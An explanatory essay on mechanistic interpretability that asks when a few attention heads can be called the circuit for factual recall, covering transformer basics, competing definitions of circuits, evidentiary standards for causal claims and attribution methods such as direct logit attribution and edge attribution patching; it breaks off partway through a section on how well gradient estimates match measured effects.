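# Can a small set of attention heads be called a circuit for factual recall? Standards of evidence for circuit claims

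## How language models recall facts, and what researchers call a circuit

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next word is. Given "The capital of France is", a competent model ranks "Paris" at or near the top, although the prompt does not contain the answer. The model learned the fact during training and stores it somewhere in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training sets. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how such computations work. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Researchers in the field often report that a few parts of a model, usually attention heads, form "the circuit" for some behaviour.

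### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and splits "The capital of France is" into five. The transformer then converts each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a very large one.

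From there on the model keeps one vector for each token position and adds to it, layer after layer. This running sum is the residual stream. Every layer makes two additions, one from its attention heads and one from its MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron, a plain block of artificial neurons). Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the step as

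$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the summed output of that layer's attention heads, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the output of its MLP layer. Nothing in this scheme overwrites anything. A later component can cancel what an earlier one wrote only by adding the negative of it.

An attention head moves information between positions. At "is", a head computes a weight for each position up to and including "is", and the weights sum to one. It then mixes what it reads at those positions in proportion to the weights and adds the result to the residual stream at "is". A head "attends to" France when its weight on that position is large. Elhage and colleagues point out that one set of learned numbers determines which positions the head reads from, and a separable set determines what it takes from them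 and what it writes at the destination. So a head can read "France" and write something that raises the score of "Paris", rather than copying literally. The heads in a layer run independently and in parallel, and their outputs add up.

An MLP layer transforms the vector at each position and adds the result back to that vector, without access to any other position. Any information that reaches "is" from "France" must therefore pass through at least one attention head.

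After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. If the model outputs the token with the highest logit, and that token is "Paris", the sentence ends correctly.

### Recalling a fact and copying a name

Researchers divide a fact into a subject (France), a relation (capital of) and an attribute (Paris). In factual recall, the prompt names the subject and the relation but not the attribute, which the model supplies from what it learned in training. Geva and colleagues score only the first token of the attribute, so "Wash" counts as "Washington", and they study only prompts that the model already gets right.

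Prompts must be chosen carefully so that they don't contain the attribute. Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), who assembled prompts for ten relations in *Time Course MechInterp*, excluded cases such as asking which city the Leaning Tower of Pisa is in. A model that answers "Pisa" may know the fact, or it may be repeating a word from the prompt. They also excluded "The Eiffel Tower is located in", for which both "Paris" and "France" are correct.

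A model can complete the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" by copying alone, because the answer, "Mary", is already in the sentence. Attention heads could in principle do this by themselves, since their function is to move information between positions. Factual recall requires more, because at some step between "France" and "Paris" the weights have to supply information that isn't in the prompt.

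Geva and colleagues proposed the most common account of that step after experiments that blocked attention between chosen positions. It has three stages. First, early MLP layers enrich the subject by adding, at the position of "France", much of what the model associates with the country, including its capital. Then information about the relation, "capital of", reaches the last token, "is". Finally, attention heads in the upper layers attend from "is" back to "France" and extract the attribute that fits the relation. When a subject spans several tokens (GPT-2 splits the name Pietro Mennea into four), the enrichment happens at the last of them, because only that token can draw on all the others. The enriched information is partly readable. When Geva and colleagues converted the late-layer vector for "Iron Man" into vocabulary tokens, "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark" ranked near the top. They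 observed extraction by attention in roughly 70% of the predictions they studied, so the account leaves a good share of recall to other routes. It is still a hypothesis, and later work has supported some of it and complicated the rest.

The ordering has held up in newer models. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, took the vector at the last token of one prompt and inserted it into the model's run on another prompt, one layer at a time. If the vector comes from a prompt about the language of France, a model working on the capital of France should switch its answer from "Paris" to "French". In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, these relation switches succeeded in more than 40% of cases from layer 10 onwards. Subject switches, which should turn "Paris" into "Tokyo", reached that rate only at layer 20. Three other models showed the same order. The tests also included items such as plurals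 and past tenses, which are recall only in a loose sense.

Enrichment looks more complicated than the outline suggests. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that must process the subject before the model can produce the attribute. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, this set typically contained several layers, often with gaps between them, and for most facts they found at least one other set that also sufficed.

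Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, give a rival account of what the heads contribute. They followed prompts about capitals through GPT-2 small, using 15 wordings and 15 countries, and singled out two heads, L9H8 and L10H0 (layer 9, head 8 and layer 10, head 0, counting from zero). On their reading, these heads carry the name of the country to the last position, where later MLP layers turn "France" into "Paris". In the three-stage account, the heads deliver the answer itself. The two accounts partly overlap, because L9H8 can also map some countries to their capitals by itself. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) describes recent work as pointing to several mechanisms whose contributions add up, which would leave room for both accounts.

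### Where the word "circuit" comes from

The term "circuit" came into this field from the study of image models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and defined a circuit as a subgraph of the network, made up of a set of features and the weights that connect them. A feature is a direction in a layer's activations, often a single neuron, that responds to some recognisable property of the input. One of their circuits detects cars by combining earlier features for windows in the upper part of its field of view with features for wheels in the lower part, and this arrangement can be read directly from the weights. Many of the circuits they studied had fewer than a dozen features. They also proposed a test, that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights.

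Elhage and colleagues extended the programme to transformers the following year. They worked mostly with toy models that had at most two layers and no MLP layers. They called this omission a major weakness and explained that they had had much less success in understanding MLP layers. They also used "circuit" for each of the two halves of a single head. The "QK circuit" determines where the head attends, and the "OV circuit" determines how the attended token affects the output. "Circuit" in a paper about attention can thus refer to part of one head or to dozens of heads together.

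The larger sense became common with *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification (IOI). The sentence about Mary, John and the drink is an IOI prompt. John is the subject of the last clause and Mary is the indirect object, so the model should finish with "Mary". It can get this right by listing the names so far, removing any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues reported a circuit of 26 attention heads that carries out this procedure. Its nodes are whole heads, a coarser unit than Olah's features, and the experiments did not alter the MLP layers.

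IOI has since become the standard test case for methods of finding and checking circuits. The answer is a single token, which makes scoring easy, researchers can vary the names, places and objects at will, and they can compare their results with a published circuit. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose the task, still on GPT-2 small, for much the same reasons. Much of what the field knows about how reliable its methods are therefore comes from a task whose answer appears in the prompt, which limits how far it applies to recall. Setting the MLP layers aside is a reasonable start when explaining a copying task, but both accounts of factual recall above give those layers an essential role.

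### The model as a graph, and a way to keep score

Circuit claims of this kind treat the model as a graph. The nodes are its components, and an edge runs from one component to any later one that can read its output. Every component writes to the residual stream and all later components read from it, so almost every component connects to all later ones. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads (twelve in each of twelve layers) and twelve MLP layers. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026), a paper on automating the search for circuits, also counts the token input and the final logits, for a total of 158 nodes. There are roughly 32,000 edges, partly because each head has three separate inputs, two that determine where it attends and one that determines what it passes on. A circuit is a small selection of these nodes and edges, together with the claim that the selection is responsible for some behaviour, so a list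 of heads alone leaves the edges unspecified.

To say that a component matters, researchers need a number for how well the model is doing. The usual one is the logit difference, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives "Paris" a logit of 15 and "Rome" a logit of 12. The logit difference is 3. Softmax works with exponentials, so the ratio of the two probabilities is

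$$\frac{P(\text{Paris})}{P(\text{Rome})} = e^{15-12} = e^{3} \approx 20$$

and the model rates "Paris" about twenty times as likely as "Rome". Now someone disables a head, and "Paris" falls to 13 while "Rome" stays at 12. The difference is down to 1 and the ratio to about 2.7, so losing the head cost two of the three units on this prompt. Had both logits fallen by 2, the difference would have stayed at 3. The measure ignores any change that affects the two answers equally, which is convenient for isolating the choice between them.

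The logit difference also ignores every token other than the two being compared. Over 100,000 IOI sentences, Wang and colleagues found an average logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, and the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Yet the average probability of the right name was only 49%, with most of the remainder going to words outside the comparison. Similarly, a large logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" does not guarantee that the model would output "Paris".

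Suppose that disabling the two heads Lv and colleagues identified sharply reduces the logit difference on a set of prompts about capitals. The heads may extract the capital, or they may only move the country's name to a position where MLP layers can use it, in which case the fact is stored elsewhere. Lv and colleagues also found L10H0 active on a variety of other tasks, so part of what it does may have little to do with countries. Another relation may also depend on different heads. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) reports that in four models, changing the relation shifted attention to the subject from some heads to others at every layer.

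Some researchers who work on such prompts are careful about using the word "circuit". Agarwal states that the timing results do not amount to a complete circuit, and Khadka lists the recall of capitals as a behaviour for which nobody has published a sparse circuit. What, then, have researchers found if a handful of the 144 heads matters greatly for a set of fact prompts?

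## What the claim "these heads are the circuit" asserts

The answer depends on what the researchers mean by a circuit, and current papers use at least three definitions.

The strictest definition of a circuit in common use comes from work on automated circuit search. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) defines a model's circuit for a task as the minimal subgraph that is faithful to the whole model's behaviour on that task. A subgraph is faithful if the model still performs as before when researchers corrupt every edge outside it. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) uses the same definition and adds that such circuits, which often contain less than 5% of a model's edges, completely explain the model's mechanisms.

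Minimality is hard to establish because the number of possible subgraphs doubles with every added edge. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) drops the requirement on the grounds that the search is intractable. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) instead define a circuit operationally as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance on the task. They acknowledge that the result depends on how one draws the graph, selects the edges and measures faithfulness. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes circuits more loosely still, as components and interactions that "jointly contribute" to a behaviour.

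The remaining definition also requires that a person can understand the circuit. Wang and colleagues looked for a subgraph that is responsible for the task and that a person can follow, which is why they presented their 26 heads along with a three-step procedure for finding the right name. Researchers can find a subgraph without explaining what each component in it does, and *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) treats these as separate tasks.

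### The same heads under different definitions

Wang and colleagues compared their IOI circuit with a version about half its size. The smaller version kept the three Name Mover heads, which copy the remaining name to the output, and most of the heads that steer them. With the other heads knocked out, it reproduced the model's logit difference about as well as the full circuit did, so it is a circuit by the operational definition.

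Wang and colleagues also knocked out the three Name Movers in the complete model. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that don't normally copy the name began to do so. They added eight of these "Backup Name Movers" to their circuit. The stripped-down version has no backups, so it fails without its Name Movers, while the complete model can still find the name. The stripped-down version therefore omits an important part of how GPT-2 small does the task.

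Under the strict definition, the 26 heads are not minimal if half of them do as well, and we would oddly have to prefer the worse explanation. Wang and colleagues avoid this by defining "minimal" differently, keeping a head if removing it makes a difference once certain other heads are also gone. All 26 qualify, some with an effect of around 1% of the original logit difference. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) instead removed edges from the published IOI circuit without allowing for backups. About 20% could be removed without loss, so the circuit is not minimal by their test.

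### Seven assertions in one sentence

A claim that five heads are the circuit for factual recall contains at least seven assertions, and different findings would refute each one.

| Assertion | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| The heads contribute to recall | Changing their output leaves the answer alone, and no other component is compensating |
| The model needs them | The model still answers "Paris" without them |
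| It needs them for recall in particular | Removing them does just as much harm to unrelated abilities, such as copying a name |
| They are enough | The model fails once researchers disable everything that the claim leaves out |
| They do the job described | A head that supposedly writes the capital turns out to write the country's name |
| A repeated search finds them again | A fresh sample of the same kind of prompt yields a different set |
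| The result holds elsewhere | Other wordings, relations or models rely on different heads |

Evidence for one of these claims may not support another. The Name Movers clearly contribute to the IOI answer, but the model performs almost as well without them. So a small drop in performance after ablating a head doesn't refute the claim that the head contributes.

The claim that the heads are enough usually rests on an unstated assumption. For the IOI circuit, the assumption is that the MLP layers keep running. In Wang and colleagues' preliminary checks, GPT-2 small could still do the task after they knocked out any single MLP layer except the first, but not after they knocked out all the MLP layers after the first. The assumption matters more for recall. If the model still produces "Paris" with only five heads and all twelve MLP layers running, the MLP layers may be recalling the fact.

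Researchers can test a claim about what attention heads do by using it to predict new behavior. If GPT-2 small discards names that occur twice, then repeating the correct name, Mary, as well as John should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" into their stories, and the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, compared with only 0.4% when the inserted sentence repeated John instead. This supports their description, although they concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

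Shi and colleagues turned some of these assertions into statistical tests. Their ideal circuit performs as well as the whole model and has no superfluous edges, and knocking it out leaves only performance that is unrelated to the model's own. They tested six circuits from the literature. The two synthetic ones, compiled into transformers from known programs, passed every test. Of the four found in trained models, the circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed two tests, the one for completing Python documentation passed one, and the IOI circuit and the one for picking a later year passed none.

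Despite these failures, the IOI circuit reproduced the model's behaviour better than random selections of edges did, even when those selections contained 90% of the model. The heads that Wang and colleagues found have a special role in the task, but that role is less exclusive than it would be in an ideal circuit.

### The argument, premise by premise

Papers often go from an ablation result to a circuit in one step. Written out for recall, the argument needs quite a lot more:

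1. Stated: ablating these heads lowers accuracy on these prompts.
2. Unstated: accuracy falls because the heads' information is missing, and the ablation did no other damage.
3. Unstated: accuracy on these prompts measures recall, as opposed to copying or guessing a famous city.
4. Unstated: the heads matter for recall in particular, and not for producing sensible text in general.
5. Unstated: nothing outside the set does an essential part of the work.
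6. Unstated: the heads work together as one mechanism, with known connections and roles.
7. Unstated: no other set of components would pass the same tests.
8. Unstated: these prompts represent factual recall, and the model recalls every kind of fact in the same way.
9. Conclusion: these heads are the circuit for factual recall.

Some of these are easier to defend than others. To avoid disrupting the rest of the model, Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output with an average rather than with zero. Setting it to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on its average value.

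The premise that the heads work together is harder to establish, because common methods score components one at a time. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) describes activation patching as estimating each component's "natural indirect effect", roughly the part of a change in the output that passes through that component, and warns of hidden interaction effects. Suppose either of two heads can supply "Paris" alone. Disabling one changes nothing, so each looks irrelevant when tested separately, although the model fails when both are disabled.

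If either account of recall from the previous section is right, MLP layers are essential to recall. The premise that nothing outside the set is essential would then be false for any set without MLP layers, and a list of heads could at best be the attention part of a circuit for recall.

The step from "these prompts" to "factual recall" gets the least attention. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that a task is a human concept that researchers never specify formally. They collect a dataset to represent it and run a search that returns a single circuit. They assume, without saying so, that a single mechanism carries out the task. If a model used one set of heads for capitals and another for official languages, a search over both kinds of prompt would return one combined set, with no sign that it came from two. *Certified Circuits* (2026)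 also warns that a circuit may fit accidental cues in its dataset and miss the concept. For example, a search on a dataset of fifteen countries could easily find heads that process country names regardless of the question.

### Part of a circuit, a circuit, the circuit

*Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) introduces factual recall with the prompt about France, then describes "the circuit" as involving subject processing and heads that route information about the subject to the last position. The definite article is normal in the field, but it adds a lot to the claim.

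To call five heads part of a circuit, a researcher needs evidence that they contribute to recall specifically, but the rest of the circuit can remain unknown. "A circuit" is a stronger description, since the set should be enough to produce the behaviour and should include any MLP layers it depends on. "The circuit" also suggests that nothing is missing and that there is no alternative. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) makes the expectation that nothing is missing explicit when it describes circuits as aiming to capture entire task mechanisms.

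Uniqueness is harder to establish. Wang and colleagues give a toy example in which a model runs two identical circuits side by side and succeeds if either one does. Each circuit passes a test of whether it works alone, and a researcher who finds one has no reason to look for the other. Hochman and colleagues found that most facts had more than one sufficient set of layers, which suggests that the same may happen in factual recall. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted structurally different but interchangeable circuits for one copying task, and they object to phrases such as "the IOI circuit" because a task may have more than one circuit.

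The phrase "the same circuit" also needs a definition. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports that whether two checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) appear to share a circuit can depend on the analyst's choices, such as the kind of ablation and whether the analyst compares lists of edges or sets of heads.

### What would let the data single out a cause

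Ablation results often fit more than one explanation. For example, L9H8 may write the capital, or it may only carry the country's name. Disabling it on a thousand more prompts would not show which is true, because the score for "Paris" would fall in either case.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply terms from causal inference to this problem. Explanations that the available experiments cannot tell apart form an equivalence class. A quantity is identifiable if the evidence can determine it, or at least narrow it to one such class. Identification assumptions are the conditions under which a quantity is identifiable. For L9H8, one might assume that no later MLP layer converts countries into capitals. The drop would then be evidence that the head writes "Paris" itself, and another experiment could check the assumption.

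Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Joshi and colleagues also distinguish claims about correlations, claims about the effects of interventions, and claims about what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Ablation normally supports a claim of the second kind, about an average effect over a set of prompts. "Without these heads, the model would not have said 'Paris' here" is a claim of the third kind. An average effect can't establish it, because the average can be large even if ablation has no effect on some prompts.

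In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence. Typical phrases included "the circuit". They graded claims largely by their verbs, and they acknowledge that a verb like "encodes" may just be convention in the field. The figure is therefore a better measure of loose wording than of error, and they attribute the mismatch to the field's young terminology rather than to unreliable findings.

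Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want authors to disclose their identification assumptions. Their slogan is "Validation is not identification". A validation metric, such as the drop in logit difference, measures the effect of an intervention but doesn't show why that effect supports one mechanism over its rivals. For activation patching, they list three assumptions that usually go unstated: the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, patching doesn't activate dormant parallel pathways, and the metric reflects the property of interest.

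They propose that a paper state in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim and, if so, what strategy it uses to identify the cause. The main text would then list the assumptions by number and give, for each core assumption, a test, an analysis of what happens if it fails, or a finding that would count against it. It would also discuss how the conclusions change if a key assumption is false. A paper on capitals might have to state that "no component outside these five heads carries the capital to the last position", and a reviewer could then ask for an experiment that tests this.

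Lin and Liu support the proposal with an audit. One coder examined ten papers, chosen for relevance and not at random. The coder found that none had a dedicated section on identification assumptions, although six discussed such assumptions in part. Five papers offered a validation metric as causal support without separating the two, and three more did so with caveats. Two coders then classified 30 papers. Again none had a dedicated section, and between 19 and 26 substituted a metric for an assumption, depending on how one resolves the coders' disagreements.

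The larger audit is weaker evidence than it seems, because the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which can hardly show whether the body of a paper contains a section on assumptions. They also agreed on how fully a paper disclosed its assumptions for only 57% of papers. Lin and Liu say that the audit illustrates their position and does not estimate how common the problem is.

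They are also somewhat harsh on the IOI paper, faulting Wang and colleagues for not engaging with parallel pathways. Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads, devised a completeness test because of them, and reported that their circuit failed the hardest version of it. But they did not state plainly, next to their claim, what the claim depends on.

### The case for loose usage

Mechanistic interpretability is a young field and may need a loose definition of "circuit". In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe reverse engineering as a cycle in which researchers break a network into parts, guess what the parts do, test the guesses, and revise either the guesses or the division into parts. They doubt that attention heads are the right parts, since a single head can respond to several unrelated things. On this view, a rigorous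 proof that five heads are the unique circuit for recall would be premature, because researchers may divide the model differently in the next round of work.

Provisional circuits have also led to new findings. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads only because they had a provisional list of Name Movers to knock out. They defend narrow case studies by comparing them to model organisms in biology, where studying one species closely leads to discoveries that apply to others.

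Joshi and colleagues concede that findings without a guarantee of generalising "might suffice for exploration". They reserve their objection for uses such as safety-critical deployment, where someone has to know when a method will stop working. They also discuss the more pragmatic view that researchers should judge interpretability by success on well-chosen practical tasks. They answer that success on such a task carries over to the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would work for the task but fail for the goal. Lin and Liu reply that authors who don't want to make causal claims can describe what they observed, but accept that disclosure sections could turn into boilerplate.

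Loose use of "circuit" is easiest to defend when authors say they are using the term loosely, as Bayat Makou and colleagues do with their operational definition. It is much harder to defend when a paper refers to "the circuit for factual recall" after a single ablation experiment, because readers will take the phrase to cover relations and models that nobody tested. "Candidate heads for recalling capitals in GPT-2 small" would be just as useful for exploratory work.

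## Attribution: which heads appear to write the answer

To find candidate heads, researchers usually start with attribution, which estimates how much each component contributes to the output without changing anything inside the model. It takes little compute because a few passes through the model are enough to score every head. Some methods measure each component's contribution directly from the residual stream, and others use gradients.

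### Direct logit attribution

At the last token of "The capital of France is", the final residual stream is the sum of the vector the model started with and everything that the heads and MLP layers added at that position. The model computes the logit for "Paris" by taking the dot product of this sum with a fixed vector for "Paris". The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the logit splits into one share per component:

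$$\text{logit}(\text{Paris}) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(x^{0} + \sum_{\ell,h} a^{\ell,h} + \sum_{\ell} m^{\ell}\Big)\cdot u_{\text{Paris}}$$

Here $x^0$ is the starting vector, $a^{\ell,h}$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $\ell$, $m^\ell$ is the output of that layer's MLP, and $u_{\text{Paris}}$ is the fixed vector for "Paris". The model rescales the residual stream just before scoring by dividing it by $\sigma$. Because $\sigma$ depends on the whole sum, researchers hold it at the value it had on the prompt. The direct logit attribution (DLA) of a head is $a^{\ell,h}\cdot u_{\text{Paris}}/\sigma$. In a toy model whose vectors have two numbers, if a head writes (2, 1) after rescaling and the vector for "Paris" is (0.5, 1), the head contributes 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2 to the score for "Paris".

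The table below gives invented contributions from three heads and one MLP layer to three possible answers.

| Component | "Paris" | "Rome" | "French" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Head B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Head C | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| MLP layer | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Sum | 7.0 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

Which heads look important depends heavily on which wrong answer the researcher compares with the correct one. In this example, the model's top answer is "Paris", although Head A's output alone would rank "French" first, Head B's would tie "Paris" with "Rome", and the MLP layer's would favor "Rome". The logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" is 2.5, of which Head A contributes 2.0, Head C 1.0, Head B nothing and the MLP layer −0.5. If we compare "Paris" with "French" instead, Head B contributes 1.5 and Head A contributes −0.5, so Head A appears to work against the correct answer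 even though it supplies facts about France.

### Many partial contributions

*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) applied DLA to factual recall in the open model Pythia-2.8b, using 106 handwritten prompts that covered ten relations, such as a country's capital, an athlete's sport and a scientist's university. The researchers kept only prompts for which the correct attribute was among the model's ten most likely next tokens, and it usually ranked first. For each prompt, they also listed other attributes of the subject and answers that fit the relation but belong to other subjects. When the prompt asks for the Eiffel Tower's country, the first list includes "Paris" and "iron", and the second includes "Pakistan" and "China".

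A head's output is a sum with one term for each position the head attends to, so Chughtai and colleagues could divide each head's DLA between the subject tokens and the relation tokens. They averaged the two parts over all prompts with the same relation. They classed a head as a subject head if the subject tokens accounted for more than ten times as much DLA as the relation tokens, as a relation head if the reverse was true, and as a mixed head otherwise.

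Subject heads supply attributes of the subject whatever the prompt asks. When the prompt asks for Michael Jordan's country, for example, a subject head still adds a good deal to "basketball". Relation heads raise the logits of a whole category of answers. On prompts about capitals, they raise many cities without favoring the right one. Mixed heads do both. On the prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, the relation tokens contributed 1.08 to "games" and 1.03 to "basketball" through the mixed head L22H15. The subject tokens added another 0.40 to "basketball", more than to any other word, which put "basketball" first overall. At the last position, the MLP layers behave much like relation heads and raise many answers of the right type.

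After excluding several components that push against the answer, Chughtai and colleagues found that MLP layers contributed 30% of the correct attribute's logit across the dataset, mixed heads 27%, relation heads 24% and subject heads 18%. Cutting any group's direct connection to the logits made the model's predictions worse. They call this pattern additive, meaning that several different contributions, most of them too weak or unspecific alone, sum to the right answer. They illustrate it with a toy model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One part adds 1 to "true" if the number is even, and another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3. "True" needs more than 1.5 to win, so it wins only when both parts contribute.

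When a mechanism is additive, there is no obvious cutoff for which components to include. A researcher who keeps the five heads with the highest DLA for capitals leaves out the MLP layers and many smaller contributions from other heads. The mix of head types also changes with the relation. Among the top ten heads for sports, Chughtai and colleagues counted two subject heads, one relation head and seven mixed heads, while for countries they counted four subject heads, two relation heads and four mixed heads. One subject head, L22H17, extracts basketball but no other sport, so whether it made the list would depend on which athletes were in the sample.

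The logit difference misses some of the heads that contribute to the answer. Chughtai and colleagues object that subtracting John's logit from Mary's in the IOI study isolates how the model picks the right name but leaves out how it determines that a name should come next. Similarly, scoring "Paris" against "Rome" in a recall task would miss the heads that make the model answer with a city at all. Whether those heads belong to the mechanism is a matter of definition, but a paper should state which of the two questions it addresses.

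Chughtai and colleagues describe the boundaries between head types as somewhat arbitrary and don't claim to have found every mechanism. They found the same three types in GPT2-XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9b, but studied those models in much less detail. In Pythia-6.9b, relation heads often favoured the correct attribute while attending only to the relation tokens. One of them, L26H6, wrote "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. The preference disappeared when the researchers blocked attention from the relation to the subject, which suggests that earlier heads had copied facts about the athlete onto the word "sport". DLA can identify the position a head reads from, but the information may have originated at another position.

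### Heads that pass the subject on

A researcher can also project a head's output onto "France" to see whether the head carries the subject. Lv and colleagues did this for L9H8 and L10H0, the two heads they singled out in GPT-2 small. The more strongly each head attended to the country, the further its output pointed towards the country's name (correlations of 0.77 and 0.90). Lv and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the heads deliver "France" to the last position.

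Their evidence that an MLP layer then turns "France" into "Paris" comes mainly from layer 10. Before the output of that layer's MLP joins the residual stream, the country is more probable than the capital, and afterwards the capital is ahead. Yet when they converted the MLP's output into word probabilities by itself, both words came out at about zero. The output is almost perpendicular to both words' vectors, with cosine similarities of 0.05 and 0.03. (A cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are perpendicular.)

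Lv and colleagues argue that a small part of the layer's output pushes the residual stream away from "France" and towards "Paris", which is enough because the two words were nearly tied. The part of the output that lies in the plane of the two words' vectors has a cosine similarity of 0.36 with the direction from country to capital, which they concede is not especially high. The similarity rises to 0.95 once they subtract what the layer only amplifies or cancels from the heads, though this depends on a regression method of their own. Regardless of whether that method is sound, someone looking only for outputs that decode to "Paris" would have dismissed the layer. Lv and colleagues therefore recommend caution when decoding a single component's output.

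They also found that the last layer of every model they studied lowers the probability of the correct answer. In GPT-2 small, counteracting this raised the average probability of the capital from 5.5% to 25.9%. An account of how the model arrives at its output should therefore include components with large negative scores, which a list of the top-scoring heads would leave out.

### Estimating effects from gradients

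DLA counts only what a component adds directly to the final sum at the last position. The early MLP layers that enrich "France" act at an earlier position, so DLA includes their contribution in the scores of the heads that later read from that position, not in the MLP layers' own scores. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda introduced in 2023, estimates a component's total effect, including effects that pass through later layers.

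It approximates activation patching. A researcher runs the model on a clean prompt ("The capital of France is") and on a corrupted one ("The capital of Italy is"). To measure a head's effect, they would rerun the clean prompt with that head's activation $a$ replaced by its value $a+\delta$ from the corrupted run, and record the change in some score $M$, such as the logit difference. Each head needs its own run. Attribution patching instead calculates the gradient of $M$, which gives the rate at which the score changes as each number in the activation changes, and assumes that this rate holds all the way to the corrupted value:

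$$\underbrace{M(a+\delta)-M(a)}_{\text{measured effect}} \;\approx\; \underbrace{\nabla_a M\cdot\delta}_{\text{estimate}}$$

This is a first-order approximation, since it replaces a curve with its tangent at the starting point. A single backward pass computes the gradients for every component.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same idea to the connections between components. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, score the edge from an earlier component $u$ to a later one $v$ as

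$$(z'_u - z_u)\cdot\nabla_v L$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the metric with respect to the input of $v$. They rank the edges by the absolute value of this score and keep the top ones as the circuit. The whole procedure takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges there are. On two of three tasks, it recovered circuits that people had found by hand better than ACDC, an automated search that tests edges by intervening on them.

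Attribution patching's straight-line estimate fails when the model's response is flat near the clean prompt and steep further away, as is often the case with attention. Suppose, with invented figures, that a head can attend to only two positions and puts 99% of its attention on "France". The softmax that produces attention weights is nearly flat there, so a small change in the attention scores makes almost no difference. If the corrupted prompt lowers the score for "France" by 6 units relative to the other position, the straight line predicts that attention falls from 99% to 93%, but it actually falls to 20%. Attribution patching would therefore badly underestimate the effect of a change that acts through this head's attention, and the error grows as the head's attention on the clean prompt becomes more concentrated.

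*Have Faith in Faithfulness* proposes a remedy, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). It averages the gradient over several blends of the clean and corrupted prompts:

$$(z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\Big(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e-e')\Big)$$

Here $e$ and $e'$ are the token vectors of the two prompts, and $m$ is the number of blends, usually 5. The response becomes steep somewhere between the prompts, and the average includes some of that slope. *Beyond Patching* (2026) gives the same reason for preferring EAP-IG, that a gradient taken at a single flat point underestimates important edges.

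*Have Faith in Faithfulness* compares EAP and EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small. One task, which is close to factual recall, has 190 prompts such as "Tirana, the capital of", which should continue with "Albania". Circuits from EAP-IG reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as those from EAP, but circuits built from measured effects sometimes did better than either. The paper also finds that a circuit can share most of its components with a known circuit and still reproduce the behaviour poorly. This weakens the comparison with ACDC, because Syed and colleagues judged success by overlap with published circuits.

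### How closely the estimates match measurements

Syed and colleagues checked their approximation on a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects and were, on average, about twice as large as those effects. They were too large, rather than too small as in the attention example, because the response started steep and then levelled off.

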